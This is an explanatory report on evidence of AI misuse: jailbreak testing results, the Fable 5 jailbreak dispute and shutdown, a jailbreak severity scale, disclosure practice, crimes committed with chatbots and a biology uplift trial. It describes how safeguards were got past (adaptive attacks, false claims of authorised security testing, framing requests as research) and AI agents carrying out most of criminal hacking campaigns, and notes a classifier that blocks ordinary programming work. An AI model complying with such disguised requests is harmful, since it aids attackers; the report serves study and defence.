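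By January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on an improved version without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS, though they still found narrower ones.

0DIN, a company that pays outside researchers for jailbreaks, tests every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. 0DIN also sells security software, which gives it a reason to stress that some jailbreaks always work. The counts don't distinguish trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones. Even so, the drop suggests that a published jailbreak doesn't work for long if the developer works hard on its safeguards.

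### What expert testers find

Britain's AISI has tested many companies' models over several years. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but they have become harder to find in some areas. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives the time as rising from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. That comparison covers biological misuse in two models released six months apart. AISI's more recent published results mostly concern hacking:

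| Model | Date | What AISI found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | A universal jailbreak for hacking, after six hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | A jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to long agent tasks within days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some within hours |

The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. CNAS reports the Fable 5 result from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the one AISI found was presumably narrower than those it found for OpenAI's models.

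The GPT-5.6 results are the most worrying. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that the jailbreaks worked in long hacking tasks and seemed to leave the model's skill intact. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI has since put more work into refusals. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, reports that the newer Astra model refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

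These times depend on both the safeguards and the attackers' methods. AISI developed a stronger way of attacking closed models in February 2026, and CNAS thinks this method has made jailbreaks easier to find again. Few hobbyists could match AISI's experts, so a jailbreak that takes AISI six hours to find may take an amateur weeks, or the amateur may never find it.

Amateurs have a better chance against less protected models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher said the team needed between about 30 minutes and five hours to break the latest models, depending on the company. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, which a hobbyist can afford. The testers didn't break GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. But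 AISI had broken GPT-5.6 Sol within hours that summer, so one team's failure to break a model doesn't mean another team will fail too.

The AISI researcher also explained why a model can do well in official tests and still embarrass its developer on social media within a day. Companies concentrate their defences on a small set of dangerous requests. Toxic answers to other requests are much easier to get, and people post them online, but these posts are weak evidence of whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

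### Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 has stricter classifiers, and when they flag a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Soon after the release, an independent known as Pliny the Liberator, who has a reputation for jailbreaking new models, announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". The evidence was screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had used prompts to get past the model's refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language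 models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

Anthropic was judging its own product, and only it had the records to show which model had answered. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), which treated the restriction on cyberattacks as having failed almost at once.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) lends some support to both sides. Its automated attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests, and three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most of the attacks, but more got through than the overall figures suggested. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted as they went, which puts people who copy a prompt from a website without understanding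 it at a disadvantage.

Pliny's critics and admirers were partly arguing about different things. A jailbreak, in the ordinary sense, gets past a model's refusals, but the resulting answer may contain nothing that a search engine wouldn't have provided. The reported screenshots strongly suggest that Fable 5's refusals were imperfect, but they are poor evidence of uplift.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

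Fable 5 was probably withdrawn because of a report by Amazon's researchers, not because of Pliny's jailbreak, which Hall credits. Anthropic traces the government's order to that report, and so do the unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning.

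Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take it down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:20 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and it got its last reply just before 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

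Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

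Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report and sided with Anthropic. She said the researchers had asked for help repairing faulty code, which defenders do every day, and that turning the answers into test scripts had taken several manual steps. In her view, a model that couldn't do this would be worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic showed her the report, but she told The Atlantic it wasn't paying her.

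The administration's case was partly about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if it had fixed the flaw or paused access. An official also said that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. This argument has some merit, because an outsider who gets past the safeguards of an unusually capable model may obtain something harmless at first and something harmful later. Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match what Amazon demonstrated, but they can't by themselves show that the same method would have failed on a harder target. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos.

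In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. A few weeks later, on 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after the White House approved wider access, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. This strengthened Anthropic's objection, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks for that model, a more serious finding than the one Anthropic described. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks before release, which fits the administration's complaint that Anthropic had been too slow to act. But it is hard to explain by the severity of the jailbreaks alone why the government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended and approved wider access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

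The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. The company also says researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

By September Anthropic had loosened its rules. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that anyone may use the new model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of what Amazon reported would no longer count as a jailbreak. This supports Moussouris's view of the original request and shows that what counts as a jailbreak depends partly on what the developer forbids.

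Trajectory Labs, a contractor, also tested Fable 5.1, spending about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make it reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers got a complete working exploit only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done as well on their own, though it doesn't report testing this.

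### A scale for severity

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for judging jailbreaks, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informative, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores are added together to give the level:

| Criterion | What scores high | What scores low |
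|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that speeds up even experts | Help that existing tools already give |
| Breadth | Many targets and kinds of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | A method already public | A method that takes months to find or stays confidential |

Capability gain is essentially uplift, and it takes priority over the other three. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic's reviewers can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

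Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model just before the flaw became public in December 2021, and the model found it in 80 percent of attempts (an invented figure). The example assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell at the time, so the attacker's best alternative had no chance of success. The uplift was therefore 80 percentage points, which makes the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that gets the same output today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw and the uplift is zero.

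By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that eight other models could reproduce the demonstration and that the vulnerabilities were just as easy to find. Anthropic wrote the scale after that dispute, so it isn't surprising that the scale fits its position. The principle is still sound, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason to withdraw a product.

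Its main weakness is that the comparison includes other companies' models, however badly protected. Once one careless developer releases a model that will find a certain kind of flaw, the scores of jailbreaks that get other developers' models to find it drop towards zero. Each jailbreak may then look minor while attackers' total abilities keep growing. Cautious researchers also tend to stop at a harmless demonstration, so a method capable of much more could get a low score.

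CNAS proposes a similar scale that also measures whether a jailbreak lasts for only one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This matters most for long cyberattacks. CNAS would also have the government reproduce and assess each jailbreak, so that developers wouldn't be assessing their own models. This would have helped with Amazon's report, since Anthropic and the administration couldn't agree on how serious it was.

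### Reporting a flaw or publishing it

On Anthropic's scale, posting a jailbreak online raises its severity. A method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, but the same method gets the maximum score once it is public. The scale doesn't account for the benefits of publication, though publication can warn users and embarrass a developer into fixing a fault.

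Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a day would copy a posted jailbreak and only 2 a day would discover it themselves. If posting it forces the developer to fix it in 5 days, 1,000 people will get it, compared with 200 if the finder reports it privately and the developer takes 100 days. Posting does less harm only if the developer would otherwise have left the flaw unfixed for more than 500 days. Private reporting is therefore much safer when someone reads the reports and acts on them.

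People who report jailbreaks often get no answer from developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Developers may have a legal reason not to answer, because a record of known risks could help someone sue them later.

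Google's defence is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across many teams, so a programme for individual reports isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick response to Amazon's report supports their argument, at least for narrow jailbreaks, though Anthropic's new classifier also blocked harmless work more often.

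OpenAI and Anthropic open their bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons only to researchers they have accepted, who must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, even after a fix. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one may not be free to tell the other two. Some independent researchers refuse to sign and publish on X instead. Secrecy is easier to justify for the prompts and answers than for the fact that a jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix.

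Since the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic has run a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. The programme doesn't pay for submissions, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Publishing a jailbreak doesn't always get the flaw fixed, either. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4-Pro, so DeepSeek had apparently done nothing to block it. Unskilled attackers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. Research by Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, so old methods can remain useful to people who couldn't have invented them.

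How much imitators gain from a jailbreak depends on what other models they could use. A jailbreak for a closed model that is no better at hacking than the open-weight GLM-5.3 adds little, because anyone the closed model refuses can rent or download GLM-5.3. A universal jailbreak for the most capable closed models could give attackers abilities they can't get anywhere else, at least for the months until an open-weight model catches up. AISI reports such jailbreaks privately to developers, and an independent who found one would do the most good by doing the same.

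Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, told all the affected companies and arranged for publication after a limited delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an equivalent for AI that would also grade jailbreaks and pay the people who find them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and so knows the problem first-hand but may also have an interest in how such a body would work. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI systems straight to CERT, though it still relies on developers to respond.

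Payment matters because an independent researcher who finds a serious jailbreak could sell it to someone else. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may sell it on the black market.

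## Crimes and attacks by individuals who used AI

In the best-documented crimes of 2025 and 2026, the offenders mostly used ordinary commercial chatbots. One offender got past the safeguards by falsely claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Several were also more skilled than stories about amateurs using AI suggest.

| Case | Skill beforehand | AI used | Would it have happened without AI? |
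|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in Britain, 2025 | Apparently little | Claude | Probably not by this person |
| Break-in at a Japanese internet café chain, 2025 | Considerable, for at least one suspect | ChatGPT | Quite possibly |
| Firewall break-ins in over 55 countries, 2026 | Low to medium | At least two commercial services | Probably, on a smaller scale |
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | Army special forces | ChatGPT | Very probably |
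| Palm Springs bombing, 2025 | Home experiments with explosives | An unnamed chat application | Probably |

The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun a crime without the chatbot.

### Hacking and extortion

The ransomware seller is the clearest case of AI supplying skill that the offender lacked. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, in packages costing $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes the seller couldn't have written the encryption, or the parts that hide the program from security software, without Claude. Anthropic banned the seller's account.

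Anthropic inferred the British seller's lack of skill largely from the seller's requests to Claude, but a competent programmer in a hurry might make similar requests. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software. Anthropic doesn't report how many packages the British seller sold, or name any victims. Claude may have enabled one person to start selling ransomware, but most buyers could have bought it elsewhere, since criminals were selling it long before chatbots could program.

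Another criminal in the report used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a data theft campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. This person gave Claude a file of preferred methods along with a cover story, so they weren't obviously a beginner. Claude then did much of the work, from breaking into networks to analysing victims' finances and suggesting how much to demand. Here the AI mainly supplied labour, which can still greatly increase the harm by letting one person attack many more organisations in the same time.

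Police in Japan have arrested several teenagers who allegedly hacked companies with programs they made using ChatGPT. In December 2025 they arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of about 7.25 million membership records from the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he admitted the charges and said finding vulnerabilities was fun.

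A second suspect's background makes it harder to call this a novice's crime. Adnkronos' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that he had taught himself programming from about third grade and had once placed third in a cybersecurity competition. The program had circulated in a group chat, and the authorities suspect that others took part, including a boy who was then in sixth grade. If so, the boy may have needed a friend's finished program more than ChatGPT.

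In a similar case, it is easier to distinguish what the person did from what the AI did. In November 2025, a boy in his last year of junior high school cancelled 46,812 accounts on the streaming service Bandai Channel. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he found the vulnerability himself by analysing the company's data traffic, then used ChatGPT to create the program that exploited it. He had been programming since about the fourth grade. Finding the flaw was probably harder than writing the program, and someone who could find it could perhaps have written the program without ChatGPT, though it might have taken longer.

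Police believe three other boys, aged 14 to 16, fraudulently obtained at least 2,500 mobile phone lines from Rakuten and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency (Japan Times, 2025). According to AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), they had bought other people's passwords and card details online. ChatGPT helped them automate the fraud, but the scheme depended on this stolen data.

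Over 39 days in early 2026, someone broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic in and out of a network, in more than 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group. The attacker got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the software.

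AWS judges that the attacker's own skill was low to medium. AI wrote plans and a large set of custom programs, which would normally suggest a well-funded team. But the attacker couldn't adapt when a plan failed, and usually moved on when a target had up-to-date software or better defences. In notes on one victim, the attacker concluded that the important systems were well protected. Guessing weak passwords is an old technique and free hacking tools already existed, so the attacker could have run a smaller campaign without AI, but probably couldn't have reached as many victims.

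Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later and more extensive operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker and several financially motivated criminals each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one break-in at a software company, the attackers copied login tokens for more than 40 of its customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

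Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show what a typical criminal gets from Claude. It measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, which is sensible for hacking, but it has no comparison group and has to estimate what each attacker would have managed alone. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which is encouraging, but Fable 5 only came out in June and Mythos was never open to the public.

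### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before the explosion. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how to acquire and use explosive materials, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The local sheriff, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

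Livelsberger was a US Army Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan. Fortune (2025) reports that he also asked ChatGPT about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which anyone can look up. The materials were consumer goods. Investigators weren't sure what had set them off but thought it might have been the flash from his gun. It isn't clear that ChatGPT's answers made any difference to the explosion.

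In May 2025 Guy Bartkus, 25, died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast injured four other people, according to CBS News. Records from an AI chat application showed that he had asked how to make powerful explosions. Bartkus also had human help. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* announced charges against Daniel Park, 32, for allegedly sending and paying for large amounts of an explosive precursor. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Park had spent two weeks at Bartkus's home. Relatives told investigators that the two were "running experiments" in the garage.

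Agents also found several recipes for explosives at the house. According to The Blaze, one apparently matched the mixture used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, so that information was decades older than any chatbot. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that tests at the clinic couldn't establish whether the bomb contained the chemical Park had supplied. The AI may have saved Bartkus some time or corrected a mistake, but an accomplice, a supply of chemicals and months of preparation seem much more important.

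### Uncensored models in criminal services

None of these cases is known to involve an uncensored model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified uncensored models first and then searched for services that used them. Testing all 17,104 candidate models was impractical, so the researchers mapped which models and training datasets came from which others. They trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and as many known to have safeguards, and used it to label the rest based on each model's description and relatives.

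The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, about three quarters of them compressed copies. The researchers tested a sample of 84 and confirmed that all of them were uncensored. But the study counts any model without safeguards as uncensored, even if it never had any. The most downloaded model, with about 20 million downloads, was a base model that Mistral itself had published, and four of the top ten were EleutherAI's. Those downloads are weak evidence of demand for models whose refusals hobbyists had removed.

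Two chatbots sold on criminal forums in 2023 reportedly ran on EleutherAI's GPT-J model. This is a rare case of independents training the model behind a criminal service. GPT-J was already far weaker than ChatGPT by then, so its appeal was presumably that it didn't refuse requests.

To find services, the researchers collected 853 web applications advertised as uncensored and narrowed them to 188 likely candidates. They could identify the underlying models for 65, and 52 of those used at least one uncensored open model. Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers class sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious, although much of it is legal when it involves only adults. Their total of 43 malicious web services would be far smaller if they counted only hacking.

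About 71 percent of the 52 businesses also offered closed models or models with safeguards. One role-play service renamed two uncensored models and included GPT-4 in its more expensive subscriptions. Its operators evidently thought customers would pay more for a better model, even one with more restrictions.

The researchers also found 229 projects on GitHub that used uncensored models. They classed 14 of them, or 6 percent, as malicious, and all 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs' later figure of 25 percent uses a different definition.

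Criminal forums yielded even less. Only 32 of 16,106 listings from three forums concerned uncensored models. Of these, 20 promoted applications and the other 12 mostly offered advice on building one. The search used the names of known models, so it would have missed sellers who did not disclose which model they used. The study is good evidence that criminals know about uncensored models and sell access to them, but it counted services and advertisements rather than victims.

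### How readily models help with terrorism

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the first benchmark devoted to terrorist misuse of AI. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the results of putting almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases, and in another 15 percent they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

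Two of the models were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. They don't explain the overall result, because the other 25 would still have given usable help about 28 percent of the time if every answer from those two counted as such help and each model answered the same number of prompts. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were among the safest. Mistral's two models and the two altered ones ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed wasn't what separated the safer models from the less safe ones.

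Presenting the same request as research raised the models' compliance from 17 to 42 percent, so an attacker willing to lie about the purpose may not need an uncensored model. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms.

The benchmark probably underestimates what a persistent user could get, because it tested each question once, in English, without a jailbreak. It covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified, so the overall percentage also depends on which 26 were included. "Usable" means that the response gave more than a search would, not that anyone had carried out an attack with it, and a better answer about knives may hardly affect whether a stabbing succeeds.

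SOFX describes a joint investigation in which eight of ten mainstream chatbots helped users posing as teenagers who were planning violence. The investigation's report cites Finnish court records about a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT to research a stabbing.

### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026, the tracker listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

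A death can be linked to AI without AI having caused it. Suppose 40 of 100 attackers asked a chatbot something useful about their plans, but all 40 could have found the same answer with a search engine. A tracker like this could record all 40 cases and their deaths, even though AI had changed nothing. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will use them too, and the count will rise even if chatbots add no danger.

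The two American bombings show that a death count is a poor measure of an AI's contribution to an attack. Each bombing would add one death to the total, that of the bomber. A single mass shooting could add more than ten, even if the attacker had only asked a chatbot for directions. The tracker is still useful as a record of which tools attackers use, and it can help investigators find cases worth studying closely.

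### Whether AI changes what terrorists can do

Some terrorism researchers argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't greatly change what they can do. Terrorists have generally preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use. A chatbot can speed up propaganda, translation and research on a target, but the internet had already made these possible. People rarely become terrorists just because of something they read, so more propaganda won't necessarily bring more recruits. These researchers also worry that governments will spend limited money and attention on imagined AI plots at the expense of ordinary ones.

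*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, largely agrees. It predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial and open-source tools, with a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. Broekaret and Clarke take a middle position. They find that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, but that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time.

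The preference for simple tools can also be a reason to take the threat more seriously. An uncensored model on a private computer is cheap and easy to use, and no company can monitor or withdraw it. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, warns that developers may be creating models they can't control. Over a long conversation, a model might also help by correcting several small mistakes and encouraging someone who was having doubts, even if it never revealed a decisive secret.

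The documented bombings fit the sceptical view better. Both men had other sources of skill or materials, and neither used a method that only AI could have given him. The reply is more persuasive about what could happen than about what has happened so far. A reader can accept most of both arguments, because efficiency matters a lot when the obstacle is time or persistence. For example, the firewall attacker got into hundreds of networks without inventing anything.

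### Which tools appear, and which go unseen

Mainstream services appear far more often in these cases than hobbyists' models. The Japanese teenagers and Livelsberger used ChatGPT, and the offenders in Anthropic's reports used Claude. The firewall attacker used at least two commercial services. AWS doesn't name them, and they could have included open-weight models. The Palm Springs complaint doesn't identify the chat application.

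Some of this imbalance arises because Anthropic can examine suspicious activity on its own service and publish what it finds, while nobody has a comparable view of models that people run at home. For example, if 100 criminals used a company's chatbot and 50 ran their own models, the real ratio would be two to one. If the public learned of 20 percent of the chatbot users and 2 percent of those running their own models, it would hear about 20 people and one person respectively, and the ratio would appear to be twenty to one.

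Companies' monitoring explains only part of the imbalance. AWS learned about the firewall attacker's methods because the attacker had left plans and programs on an unprotected server, and those files would probably have revealed the use of a private model too. Police who seize a computer can also find a model stored on it, along with any saved conversations. These cases still mostly involve commercial services, so many unskilled or impulsive offenders probably prefer them to private models, which are harder to use and usually less capable.

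But careless offenders are also easier to catch. Someone cautious enough to run a private model may also be better at hiding other evidence, and offenders who make child abuse imagery do favour open models because they can run them privately. A company's records can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account belonged to the victim rather than the attacker.

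The public record also lags well behind the technology. The attack on the internet café chain took place in January 2025, but the first arrest came almost 11 months later and the second after nearly 18. At that pace, crimes committed with an uncensored GLM-5.3, available only since the autumn of 2026, may not reach a court until 2027 or 2028. The cases so far are good evidence that mainstream services were the usual choice in 2025 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence of what careful criminals are doing now.

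## Trials of novices using AI for biology

None of those crimes involved a biological weapon, so the evidence on whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology comes mainly from experiments. Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, they ask them to answer hard questions, write plans, or do harmless laboratory work that needs some of the same skills. Novices with AI have done much better on computer-based tasks than those with only the internet, but there was no clear difference in the one large wet-lab trial.

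### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the large trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, who had no more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so not all were new to biology. They worked up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for hourly pay and a completion bonus.

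The novices all took a four-hour lesson in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic with the safety classifiers switched off, so they met fewer obstacles than ordinary customers would.

Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and almost no instructions. They had to find methods online, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment, without asking anyone for help. Three of the five tasks form the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was whether a person completed all three. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out the whole process. The scientists who judged the samples didn't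 know which group had produced them.

In the table, the ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often. The brackets give the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
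| Core: keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of those differences is statistically significant.

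The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell task, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group kept their cells alive, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about 2.5 percent of the time. But the researchers compared the groups on four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold to about 1.25 percent, which this result would not meet.

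Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each step but one. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. They still suggest that AI helped people get started.

### What nine completions can rule out

With only nine completions, luck matters a great deal. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

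The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent with the internet and 40 percent with AI. Their results make an effect that large very unlikely, since the interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. A moderate effect is much harder to exclude. The trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 17 percent. Detecting the smaller rise reliably would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

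Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that AI helps at all. Active Site's summary puts the uplift for an average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

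The risk may also come more from a few capable novices than from the average one. Four people in one group and five in the other completed all the core tasks, whereas only about two in each group would have managed both DNA assembly and virus production if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. This suggests that a few capable participants did well at everything. In both groups combined, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were also more likely to succeed with the cells.

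The trial made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Active Site also notes that the virus is generally simpler to make than influenza. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for advice.

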